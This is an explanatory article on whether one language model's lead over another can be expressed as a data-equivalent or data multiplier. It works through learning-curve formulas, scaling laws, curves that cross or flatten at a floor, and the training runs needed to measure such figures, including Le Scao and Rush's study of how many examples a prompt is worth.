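# Can a model's capability advantage be expressed as an equivalent number of extra training examples?

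## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

A more capable machine-learning model can often learn a new task from fewer examples than a weaker one, so researchers can sometimes state the gap between two models as a quantity of data. In an invented example, two language models, A and B, each learn to sort customer complaints by subject. After training on 100 labelled complaints, A sorts 80 per cent of new complaints correctly. B needs 1,000 to reach the same accuracy. A's advantage looks like 900 examples, or a factor of ten. The 900 is a data-equivalent, meaning the number of extra examples a weaker model needs to match a stronger one on a stated task. The ten is a data multiplier, which is the same comparison as a ratio.

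Both numbers apply to only one task and one level of accuracy. At a target of 90 per cent, B might need 300 extra examples, or 30,000, or might never reach it. How well the figures apply beyond 80 per cent depends on how models learn from data.

### From general text to a particular task

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts, and their number is the usual measure of its size.

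*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, describes the usual order of training. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, and each round of training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular task or style of response.

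Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pre-training. OpenAI made its InstructGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Training the largest of them on answers written by human labellers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), while pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640. As Türkoğlu points out, these figures leave out the cost of collecting the labels. That is often the cost a data-equivalent would help someone estimate.

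If A and B receive the same fine-tuning on the same 100 complaints and A still does better, its advantage existed before fine-tuning and came from its size, its pre-training text or the way its developer trained it. Researchers have also expressed the benefit of pre-training as an equivalent amount of extra task data, which they call effective data transferred.

The word "data" can mean three things here, and a comparison that mixes them is meaningless. General pre-training text runs to billions or trillions of tokens and is not specific to any task. Task examples for fine-tuning are far fewer, and training on them changes the model's weights. Prompt examples are a few worked cases that the user places before the question, and they leave the weights unchanged. GPT-3's developers typically used 10 to 100 prompt examples. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, these raised the model's accuracy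 from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent. The developers left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 anything new or only helped it recognise a task it had already met in pre-training.

The 900 complaints are fine-tuning examples, and such examples vary in how much they improve a model. Türkoğlu describes an experiment by Dettmers and colleagues in which 9,000 conversation samples produced a better chatbot, on the experimenters' own benchmarks, than 450,000 samples from a public collection of instructions. An advantage of "900 examples" therefore means 900 more examples of the same kind.

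### Loss, learning curves and power laws

Accuracy is easy to grasp but coarse, since an answer is either right or wrong. Researchers who study training usually prefer the loss, a measure of prediction error on data outside the training set, where lower is better. The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, which rises to 2.30 if the probability is one tenth.

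A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it as a learner's expected loss after training on n examples, averaged over the training sets of that size that could be drawn. Averaging is needed because a single small set can give an unusually good or bad result by chance. In practice, an experimenter draws sets of several sizes, trains on each, tests on held-out examples, and repeats the process with fresh draws. A training curve instead tracks performance during a single run, which often passes through the same data several times. Many authors use "learning curve" for both, so it helps to check the label on the horizontal axis before reading a number off the chart.

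On such a chart, the data-equivalent is the horizontal distance between A's curve and B's at a chosen height. Viering and Loog warn that two curves can cross, so that one learner performs better with little data and the other with a lot. In that case, no single number describes the difference between them.

Many learning curves follow a power law over much of their length:

error(n) = a · n^(−b) + c

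Here n is the number of examples, and a, b and c are constants that the experimenter fits to the results. The constant c is the irreducible error, which this model would still have however much data it got. The exponent b sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as n grows. Halving that reducible error takes four times the data when b is 0.5, and 1,024 times the data when b is 0.1. A small difference in error can therefore correspond to a very large difference in data, which is one reason to treat large multipliers with care.

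The power law usually describes the middle of the curve. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) distinguishes a small-data region, where the model does little better than guessing, followed by the power-law region and a plateau at the irreducible error. Comparing a model still in the guessing region with one on its plateau would give a fairly meaningless number.

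*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why learning curves can follow a power law. Suppose a task consists of K equally common situations, and a learner masters each one on first meeting it. After D examples, the unmastered fraction is about e^(−D/K), which shrinks exponentially. If instead a few situations are common and many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law, most new examples repeat situations the learner has already met, while new rare ones keep turning up one at a time. The learning curve then follows a power law too. Language plausibly resembles the second case more than the first.

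Viering and Loog concluded from their review that learning curves have no universal shape, and they collected cases in which more data made a learner worse.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that predicts loss from model size, data or computation. Two such laws for language models shaped the field, though both are now mainly of historical interest. They concern pre-training text, not task examples.

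Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and in data, with an exponent of 0.095, as long as nothing else limited performance. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and doubling the data by about 0.94. Larger models also reached the same loss from fewer tokens, and the idea of a data-equivalent rests on this observation. They recommended spending extra computation mostly on size, so that ten times the computation would go to a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times the data. They said they had not investigated the small-data regime thoroughly and that their formula fitted poorly there.

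Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. From more than 400 training runs, they concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 results to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models, which made short runs look worse than they needed to and so understated how well a model could do with less data.

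The 2022 law has a form worth keeping in mind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are fitted constants here, not the two models in the complaints example. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, E is the loss from the part of language that nobody could predict, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. A small model's loss therefore cannot fall below E + A/N^α, however many tokens it is trained on.

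Later work has qualified the 2022 law. Practitioners had simplified it to a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule is optimal only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is stronger.

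A second correction concerns how the 2022 formula combines model size and data. It adds a separate term for each, so an extra token lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) measured the interaction directly and found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss slightly more than the separate terms predict. The 2022 formula erred most where size and data were furthest out of balance, and a version with one extra exponent cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. These results suggest that a token is worth slightly more to a large model than to a small one.

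Scarce data complicates this picture because the 2022 law assumes that a model trains on each token only once. When Lovelace and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same text, the larger ones overfitted sooner, meaning that they fitted the peculiarities of that text at the expense of new text. Training them for fewer passes avoided this. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 passes reached a perplexity of 17.73, compared with 20.44 for a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10 passes. (Perplexity is another measure of prediction error; lower is better.) As the 2020 work would suggest, the larger model learned more from the same text, provided that training stopped in time.

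### Why anyone wants the number

The everyday use is deciding what to buy. Viering and Loog list both choosing between models and saving on data collection among the main practical uses of learning curves. A company that has model B and wants A's accuracy can label more complaints or pay for A. If a label costs 2 dollars, again an invented figure, the 900 extra examples B needs would cost 1,800 dollars. A is the better buy only if the extra cost of running it over the life of the product is less than that.

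The other use is strategic. When one developer reaches a level of capability first, its rivals want to know what would cancel that first-mover lead. If the lead on some task is worth 900 examples and a rival can collect that many, the rival can match the leader's present performance without building a better base model. But if B's curve flattens out below 80 per cent, no amount of labelling will be enough, and the rival needs a stronger model.

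Statisticians have made this kind of comparison for a century. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, compared two formulas for estimating the spread of a population from a sample. Both give the right answer when applied to the whole population, but the result of one carries 14 per cent more weight than that of the other. Fisher compared this gain with the labour of making 14 per cent more observations, which amounts to measuring a method's advantage in data. The modern name is relative efficiency, which ProofWiki's *Relative Efficiency* defines as n₂/n₁, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes at which two estimators have the same variance, and so are equally precise. For example, with large samples from a bell-shaped population, estimating the centre equally well takes about 57 per cent more observations with the median than with the mean.

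In the textbook statistical case, the variance of each method is a constant divided by the sample size, v₁/n₁ for one and v₂/n₂ for the other. Setting them equal gives n₂/n₁ = v₂/v₁, so the same ratio of sample sizes applies at every level of precision. This may not hold for two language models, because their learning curves can have different exponents and different floors. The ratio of training examples they need then depends on the target performance.

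We need to ask whether the number exists for a given pair of models and a given task, and if it does, whether we can infer from it how long a lead lasts. The number's existence wouldn't settle how long the lead lasts, because the leader can use the extra data too. If both models train on 1,000 complaints, B reaches the 80 per cent that A reached after 100, but A has probably improved by then. How much A has improved depends on the shape of its learning curve. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) reports the surprising result that a larger model tends to help most when the training set is small. If A's advantage is of that kind, it shrinks as both models get more data, and a rival may come close to A's performance without ever having the better model.

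## Converting a lead into examples, and when no conversion exists

Reading a data-equivalent off a chart means drawing a horizontal line from one model's curve to the other's. If each curve has a formula, algebra gives the same answer and also shows when the line never meets the second curve.

Give each model a power-law learning curve as before, now in the letters that recent papers use:

L(n) = E + A·n^(−β)

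L(n) is the loss after n task examples, E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and β is the exponent. The constant A is the reducible loss, the part above the floor, after one example. From here on, a particular model's constant always has a subscript, to distinguish it from the name of model A. Model B's constant, floor and exponent are A_B, E_B and β_B.

Suppose model A has trained on n_A examples and reached a loss of L_A. B draws level when E_B + A_B·n_B^(−β_B) = L_A. Subtract the floor, divide by A_B and undo the power, and the number of examples B needs is

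n_B = (A_B / (L_A − E_B))^(1/β_B)

The data-equivalent is n_B − n_A and the data multiplier is n_B/n_A. The only part of model A's learning curve that this calculation uses is the loss it reached, so a rival can do it with its own learning curve and model A's published result.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured data efficiency by comparing methods of training on the same text. They found the amount of data, D′, at which the weaker method's fitted curve reached the stronger method's loss, then divided D′ by D, the amount the stronger method had used.

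### Equal floors and equal exponents

Take two invented models that both have a floor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.5, with A_A = 2 and A_B = 4. After 100 examples, A's loss is 1 + 2/10 = 1.2. B needs (4/0.2)² = 400 examples to match it. After 10,000 examples, A's loss is 1.02, and B needs (4/0.02)² = 40,000. The multiplier is four both times, because with equal floors and exponents the target loss cancels out:

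n_B/n_A = (A_B/A_A)^(1/β)

Fisher's comparison of statistical methods is the special case with a floor of zero and an exponent of one.

In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that one exponent fitted several network designs for machine translation. They concluded that a developer can make up for a slightly worse design with a constant factor of extra data, and can therefore choose between designs on other grounds, such as running cost. This holds only while data limits performance. Once data is plentiful, the model's capacity becomes the limit, which their formula represents with a constant.

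Kim and colleagues used similar reasoning to suggest that their gains would persist with more data. They found nearly equal fitted exponents and floors across their methods, although they expected the fits to be noisy.

### Equal floors and different exponents

If the exponents differ, the multiplier depends on how much data A has used:

n_B/n_A = (A_B/A_A)^(1/β_B) · n_A^(β_A/β_B − 1)

If both models have a floor of 1.0 and a constant of 2, with β_A = 0.5 and β_B = 0.4, A's lead measured in examples grows as the training set gets larger. B needs 316 examples to match A's 100, a multiplier of 3.2. It needs 100,000 to match A's 10,000, a multiplier of 10, and about 32 million to match A's 1 million, a multiplier of about 32.

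Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same drift when measuring compute instead of examples. They compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. With the irreducible loss subtracted, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement) as a function of scale.

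The drift can also go the other way. Give A a constant of 1 and an exponent of 0.4, and B a constant of 2 and an exponent of 0.5. A learns more from the first few examples, but B's curve is steeper. B needs 64 examples to match A's 32. At 1,024 examples the two are level, and to match what A reaches with 100,000, B needs only 40,000. The curves cross at

n = (A_A/A_B)^(1/(β_A − β_B))

The difference between the exponents is in the denominator, so a small change in either exponent can move the crossing point a long way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, derived an expression of this form for different methods of fine-tuning the same model, and found that the crossing point for one task did little to predict the crossing point for another. Their rough advice was to train only a small set of parameters with a few thousand examples, and the whole model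 with millions.

Crossings can also mislead people who choose a model from a small trial. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes a test of a common selection procedure that tries every candidate on a little data, drops the worst and gives the rest more data. The procedure almost always picked the best or second-best candidate when the candidates' curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently.

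### A floor the weaker model cannot get below

The general formula divides by L_A − E_B, the distance between A's loss and B's floor. As that distance shrinks, the number of examples grows without limit. Return to the pair with exponents of 0.5 and constants of 2 and 4, but raise B's floor from 1.0 to 1.1:

| Examples A used | A's loss | Examples B needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.200 | 1,600 | 16 |
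| 200 | 1.141 | about 9,300 | 47 |
| 300 | 1.115 | about 67,000 | 223 |
| 400 | 1.100 | no number suffices | none |

At 400 examples, A's loss equals B's floor, which B's curve approaches but never reaches. Beyond 400, A's loss is below that floor, so no number of examples would let B match it. A's lead over the same model can therefore convert to a modest number of extra examples, an enormous number or none, depending on how many examples A has trained on. In practice the conversion fails before A reaches 400 examples, because labelled data is limited. If only 20,000 labelled complaints exist, B can't match the loss A reaches with 300.

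Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, made this distinction for pre-training. They compared a large model trained on a limited budget with a smaller one given unlimited data. If the smaller model's eventual loss is below the large model's current loss, they call the gap "learnable via data scaling". If it stays above by more than a small margin, they call the gap "learnable via model scaling", and only a bigger model will close it. They argued that the usual power laws already imply gaps of this second kind, but conceded that those laws need not hold in the limit of infinite data. Experiments would have to establish whether small models stop improving at such a limit on real labelled tasks.

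The formula a researcher chooses can settle the question before anyone looks at the data. Under the 2022 law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its separate terms for size and data, a smaller model differs from a larger one only in having a higher floor. Any lead that comes from size must eventually pass the point where conversion is possible. Zhang and colleagues preferred to multiply the two terms when describing fine-tuning:

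L = E + A / (N^α · n^β)

N is again the number of parameters. Size now changes only the constant in front of the data term, so the models share a floor and the multiplier is (N_A/N_B)^(α/β) at every amount of data. Zhang and colleagues fitted both forms to the same fine-tuning runs and found that they performed similarly, though the multiplied form had a slightly smaller average error on held-out results. So two formulas that fit the measurements about equally well lead to different conclusions about whether a fixed factor of extra data will always be enough or will eventually fail.

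Neither formula fits every setting. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on a small body of text. Reducing the distinct tokens from 400 million to 100 million raised loss more for the larger models than for the smaller ones. The added form implies an equal increase for all sizes, and the multiplied form implies a smaller increase for larger models. In these runs, the larger model's lead in loss widened as data grew.

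### Why flat curves make the number unstable

Researchers often have just two losses, measured after both models trained on the same number of examples, and one fitted curve to convert them with. If both models share its floor and exponent, the multiplier is

((L_B − E) / (L_A − E))^(1/β)

The constant has cancelled. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) makes this point about its own estimates, which depend on the reference curve only through its exponent and its floor. Both can do a lot of damage. The table gives the multiplier when B's reducible loss is 10 or 50 per cent higher than A's:

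| β | B's reducible loss 10% higher | B's reducible loss 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 58 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | about 3,300 |

Where B's loss curve is flat, each extra example reduces the loss very little, so B needs many more examples to close a small gap in loss.

Exponents this small are common in language models. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.095 for pre-training data, and Zhang and colleagues fitted exponents from 0.015 to 0.15 for fine-tuning. At 0.015, a 10 per cent difference in reducible loss corresponds to about 575 times as many examples. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used fitted curves to project how much data several fields would need to reach target error rates. The projected requirements were largest for language because it had the smallest exponents.

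Theory does little to narrow down the exponent β. Simple statistical models typically have errors that fall with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, constructed a toy model that can produce any positive exponent. The experimenter therefore has to estimate β from training runs, and small errors in the estimate can change the multiplier substantially. If B's reducible loss is 50 per cent higher and the true exponent is between 0.09 and 0.11, the multiplier is between 40 and 90.

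The floor is even harder to estimate. If A's loss is 1.2, B's is 1.3 and β is held at 0.1, a floor of 1.0 gives a multiplier of 58. Moving the floor to 0.9 gives 18, and moving it to 1.1 gives 1,024. In a real fit the exponent would shift along with the floor, which offsets much of the error if the answer lies within the range of dataset sizes tested but is unreliable outside it. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* repeatedly fitted curves to four resampled points and found that estimates of the error and slope at a chosen dataset size stayed stable while the predicted floor varied widely. A multiplier that requires extending B's curve far beyond its last measured point therefore depends mostly on a guess about B's floor. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) avoided this problem by reporting only estimates within the range of its fitted curve.

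### Scores that rise with the logarithm of data

Many comparisons use a test score instead of a loss. The power law is the standard choice for learning curves, but researchers have also tried logarithmic and other forms when estimating data requirements, as *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) notes. The logarithmic form is

s = a + k·log10(n)

Here s is the score, a is the score after one example, and k is the number of points gained each time the data grows tenfold. A power law with a small exponent looks similar over a limited range, because n^(−β) is then nearly linear in log n.

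The complaints example from the start fits this form. Let A score 40 + 20·log10(n) and B score 20 + 20·log10(n). A reaches 80 per cent with 100 examples and B with 1,000. With equal slopes, the multiplier is

n_B/n_A = 10^((a_A − a_B)/k)

which is 10^(20/20) = 10 at every score. For 90 per cent, A needs 316 examples and B needs 3,162. The formula can't hold for ever, because A would reach 100 per cent at 1,000 examples and pass it soon after. It describes a stretch of the curve somewhere above guessing and below the ceiling.

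As before, a flat curve is a problem, because it turns a small lead into a large multiplier. A four-point lead is equivalent to 1.6 times as much data if tenfold more data adds 20 points, but to 100 times as much if tenfold more data adds only two points.

If the slopes differ, the lines cross at log10(n) = (a_A − a_B)/(k_B − k_A). Suppose A now scores 60 + 5·log10(n) and B scores 30 + 15·log10(n). With 100 examples each, A leads by 70 to 60. With 1,000 they tie at 75, and with 10,000 B leads by 90 to 80. Someone who tested only at 100 examples would report that B needs 4.6 times the data to match A. That ratio is correct at A's score of 70, but it doesn't show that B overtakes A once both have more than 1,000 examples.

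### Extra examples and multipliers are different claims

In the first invented pair, B needed 400 examples to match A's performance with 100. "B needs 300 more examples" and "B needs four times as many" both describe that result accurately, but they imply different numbers of examples for B if A has any other amount of data.

If B always needs 300 more examples than A, it needs 10,300 to match A's 10,000. If it always needs four times as many, it needs 40,000. At 2 dollars a label, the extra examples cost 600 dollars in the first case and 60,000 in the second. The gap in loss when both models train on the same 10,000 examples also differs. B's loss is 0.02 higher than A's with a fixed factor of four, but only 0.0003 higher with a fixed 300, because B then performs as A did at 9,700 examples.

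An advantage worth a fixed number of extra examples is a head start, as though A had already seen 300 task examples before fine-tuning. It becomes negligible as both models train on more data. A fixed multiplier means that A learns more from each example, so B always needs the same multiple of A's data to match it, although the gap in loss still narrows as both curves flatten. A single measurement can't distinguish the two, so the experimenter has to find n_B for at least two values of n_A, preferably far apart.

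Either number should also be reported with the task it was measured on. Kotha and Liang tested the effect of mixing general web text into the fine-tuning data on three kinds of material, with 4 million tokens of each. The gain was equivalent to having 1.09 times as much task data for computer code and up to 1.87 times as much for the other materials, so an average would describe none of the tasks.

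If accuracy always rises when loss falls, by the same rule for both models, then B matches A on both measures at the same number of examples. Measuring the lead in examples therefore has the advantage of not depending on the score's units. Bansal and colleagues found a nearly straight-line relation between loss and a standard translation score, so either should give much the same answer there. But in one of the fine-tuning settings that Zhang and colleagues studied, the correlation between prediction error and a translation-quality score across model sizes was only −0.18, where −1 would be perfect agreement. In that setting, B could match A on one measure with far fewer examples than it would need to match A on the other.

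The claim has to include the amount of data because, outside the equal-shape case, the multiplier changes with it. Xu and colleagues, for example, valued an improvement to their training method at roughly 1.3 times as much distinct text "at the 200M to 400M token budgets". Viering and Loog recommend reporting all the parameters of the best-fitting curve and the quality of the fit, which would let a reader work out the conversion at any amount of data the fit covers. A usable version of the complaints claim would be that B needs about ten times as many labelled complaints as A to reach the same accuracy, for n_A between 50 and 500.

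## Measuring the number from training runs

A claim such as "B needs about ten times as many labelled complaints as A" requires two learning curves, one for each model. The training runs that produce these curves account for most of the work and most of the error, and the arithmetic that follows is short.

### The procedure

The experimenter shuffles the labelled complaints, sets some aside for testing, and takes the first 50 of the rest as the smallest training set, the first 100 as the next, then 200, 400 and so on. These subsets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. Both models train on the same subsets. If each model had its own random 100 complaints, one might get an easier set by chance, and the chart would show this as a difference between the models.

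Every point on the chart needs its own training run. Training once on the largest set and testing the model during the run takes much less compute, but it produces a training curve instead. It also brings back the learning-rate problem that helped mislead Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, because in a run planned for 5,000 examples, the learning rate is still high after 100 examples.

Each model also needs its own tuning. The experimenter tries the same range of learning rates and numbers of passes on both models, then keeps the settings that work best for each on validation data separate from the test data. Using identical settings can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits A may be too high for B. In the complaints example, where accuracy rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in data, losing three points to poor tuning would make B appear to need 14 times A's data instead of 10.

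Two runs with the same data and settings still differ because the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights are random. A random seed fixes both. The experimenter repeats every run with several seeds, preferably reshuffling the data as well.

The experimenter then picks a score that both models reached, estimates from the neighbouring points how many examples each needed, and subtracts or divides the two numbers. The estimate should use a logarithmic axis for the examples if the curve is roughly straight on one. Suppose B scores 74 per cent after 500 complaints and 86 per cent after 2,000. A score of 80 per cent is halfway between, which corresponds to 1,250 complaints on an ordinary axis and 1,000 on a logarithmic one. The right answer in the invented example is 1,000.

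The experimenter gets an interval by repeating the calculation with different selections of the runs and reporting the range of answers. The range often extends further above the estimate than below it, because equal score errors in either direction multiply or divide the estimate by the same factor. If B never reaches A's score, the experimenter can report only a lower bound, such as "more than 20 times", where 20 is the largest ratio tested.

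### What a prompt was worth

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) is the clearest early example of this procedure. It compares two ways of fine-tuning the same model, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), so pre-training could not cause any difference between them. The same method can compare two different models.

One way was to add a "head", a new output layer trained to turn the model's internal representation of a text into a choice between classes. The other was to write a prompt. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the prompt put "Based on the previous passage" before the question and a blank after it, and the model learned to fill the blank with "yes" or "no". A head starts out with no information about the task, whereas a prompt describes it in ordinary language. Le Scao and Rush asked how many training examples that description could replace.

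They trained on 10 examples, then 15, 20, 32, 50 and so on up to the full dataset, four times at each size, for a total of 1,892 runs. Small fine-tuning runs are erratic, so they followed published advice to use a low learning rate and many steps, at least 250 even for the smallest sets. A run usually took a little under an hour on one GPU. The study, including preliminary experiments, used about 2,200 GPU-hours, which helps explain why such measurements are rare for models hundreds of times larger.

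To reduce each pair of curves to one number, they found the band of accuracies that both methods reached, measured the area between the curves inside it, and divided by the height of the band. In symbols, if n_H(y) and n_P(y) are the numbers of examples that the head and the prompt need to reach accuracy y, and the band runs from y₁ to y₂, then

average advantage = 1/(y₂ − y₁) · ∫ [n_H(y) − n_P(y)] dy

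with the integral running from y₁ to y₂. The area is in examples times accuracy points, so dividing by accuracy points leaves examples. The result is the average horizontal distance between the curves, and stretches where the head does better count against the prompt.

The table gives results for seven of their eight tasks. The middle column is the main result, for which they plotted, at each number of examples, the best score any run had reached with that many or fewer. The last column uses the average of the four runs.

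| Task | Best run | Average of runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 4,526 ± 266 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 1,139 ± 285 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 288 ± 242 | 292 ± 212 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 282 ± 34 | 72 ± 71 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 281 ± 137 | −490 ± 402 |
| CB (does the writer assert a clause?) | 90 ± 2 | 81 ± 2 |
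| WiC (is a word used in the same sense?) | −424 ± 74 | 447 ± 190 |

On most tasks the prompt was worth between a hundred and a few thousand training examples. The largest figure in the table, for MNLI, is under 1 per cent of that task's 392,702 training examples. On WiC the prompt reduced performance by as much as removing 424 examples would.

That last finding depends on how one summarises the four runs. With averages, the prompt is worth 447 examples on WiC, a change of 871 in a figure whose stated uncertainty is 74. The figure for WSC changes by almost as much in the opposite direction. Le Scao and Rush explain that a few runs failed badly, which lowers the average but doesn't affect the maximum. The maximum, in the middle column, is more useful to a developer who can train four times and keep the best model, and the average, in the last column, to one who will train once. Anyone comparing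 two language models should also choose between the maximum and the average before seeing the results.

The ± figures also understate the uncertainty. Le Scao and Rush calculated the result 16 times, each time leaving out a different combination of one of the four head runs and one of the four prompt runs, and took the standard deviation of the 16 answers. Those answers share most of their runs, so they vary less than the results of new experiments would. For a simple average of four runs, one would have to multiply the leave-one-out standard deviation by about 1.7 to get the usual standard error. The calculation also covers only differences between runs, and leaves out the effects of the learning rate, the band and the choice between best and average.

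On the eighth task, MultiRC, the curves barely overlapped because the head never did better than giving the most common answer every time. Le Scao and Rush used the whole region and reported the result, 384 ± 378, as a lower bound.

They also used a control to split the prompt's advantage into two parts. They kept the wording of the prompt but replaced answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, which the model had to learn to use. On MNLI this version was still worth 3,355 examples more than a head, and the meaningful answer words added only 150, with an uncertainty of 252. On CB, which has 250 examples, the answer words accounted for 78 of the prompt's 90-example advantage. Evidently a model with plenty of data learns what an arbitrary answer word stands for, so meaningful words help mainly when data is scarce. The two parts sum to the full advantage, apart from rounding, because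 each is an area between curves. Multipliers would have to be multiplied instead, and their averages don't combine so neatly.

### Why stretching the accuracy axis changes the answer

If the equivalent number of extra training examples is averaged over a range of scores, the result depends on the score's units, because the scale determines how much each part of the range counts. Measuring it at a single score avoids this dependence.

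The average gap between two models depends on how accuracy is scaled. In the complaints example, the gap between A and B is 90 examples at 60 per cent accuracy and 900 at 80. If every accuracy point counts equally, the average over that band is 352 examples. If the experimenter instead plots the logarithm of the error rate, reasoning that removing errors gets harder as fewer remain, the average for the same two models is 397. Going from 60 to 70 per cent accuracy removes a quarter of the errors, and going from 70 to 80 removes a third, so the upper half of the band, where the gap is larger, gets more weight.

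The choice of band matters more. The average gap is 169 examples between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy, and 535 between 70 and 80. A study with a larger dataset will usually reach higher accuracies and so report a bigger advantage for the same pair of models. The average multiplier would stay at ten on any axis and over any band, because these two curves have equal slopes.

When Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top of the curves, the prompt's advantage rose on CB and MNLI but fell on COPA and BoolQ, so no single correction works for every task. An experimenter who knows what accuracy the product needs can avoid the problem by measuring the gap at that accuracy instead of averaging.

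### Learning aptitude

More recent work summarises each model with a fitted line instead of an area. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the making of 801-30B-A3B, a base model from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The developers wanted to know how much further training could improve the model, because a base model's raw score does not reliably predict its rank after fine-tuning.

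Their answer was a measure they call learning aptitude. They fine-tune several base models on the same data for one kind of task, test each at intervals, and fit a straight line to score against the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data:

s(N) = b + k·log10(N/N₀)

This is the logarithmic learning curve again, where N is now the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ is the amount at the first test, and b is the fitted score at N₀. Cai and colleagues solve it for the amount of data each model needs to reach a target score, then divide one amount by the other. They call this ratio data savings, which is the same quantity as a data multiplier.

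They compared their model with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model from Alibaba with the same network design, on two tests. BFCL measures how well a model calls software functions, and SWE-bench Pro measures how well it fixes problems in real software projects.

| | 801-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, step 55 | 31.32 | 40.04 |
| BFCL, step 3,485 | 48.65 | 46.26 |
| BFCL, points per tenfold data | 8.62 | 3.33 |
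| SWE-bench Pro, step 30 | 26.95 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, step 1,922 | 43.37 | 8.76 |
| SWE-bench Pro, points per tenfold data | 9.15 | 5.03 |

On BFCL, the new model starts well behind Qwen3 but finishes 2.39 points ahead. Qwen3 gains 3.33 points with each tenfold increase in data, so it would need 10^(2.39/3.33), or about 5, times the data to close the gap.

That figure is uncertain because it extends Qwen3's line to about 18,000 steps, when the run stopped at 3,485. If the final gap had been one point smaller, the multiplier would have been 2.6, and if it had been one point larger, 10. The figure also applies only to the new model's final score. The new model's slope implies that it reached Qwen3's final score of 46.26 in roughly 1,840 steps, which gives a multiplier of only 1.9. At the start of training Qwen3 was ahead. It scored 40.04 after 55 steps, and the new model would have needed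 about ten times as many to match that.

The straight lines are also only approximate. Lines drawn from each model's first score at the fitted slopes would cross near step 2,450, but the new model was already ahead at step 697 and led at every shared test after that. Someone who stopped early and used such lines to predict the crossing would have overestimated the step by a factor of at least 3.5.

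On SWE-bench Pro, the same calculation gives no usable equivalent for the 34.61-point gap. Qwen3's slope is 5.03 points per tenfold increase in training, so the multiplier is 10^(34.61/5.03), or about 7.6 million, and Qwen3 would need about 15 billion training steps. Nobody has that many examples of software repair, and nobody knows whether the line would stay straight for even the first few tenfold increases.

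The multiplier is so large partly because Qwen3 scored zero on its first three tests, up to step 120, which flattens the fitted line. A line from the last zero to the final score rises 7.3 points with each tenfold increase in training, which lowers the multiplier to about 57,000. That is still useless, and the change by a factor of more than 100 confirms that the fit can't be used to estimate a point so far away.

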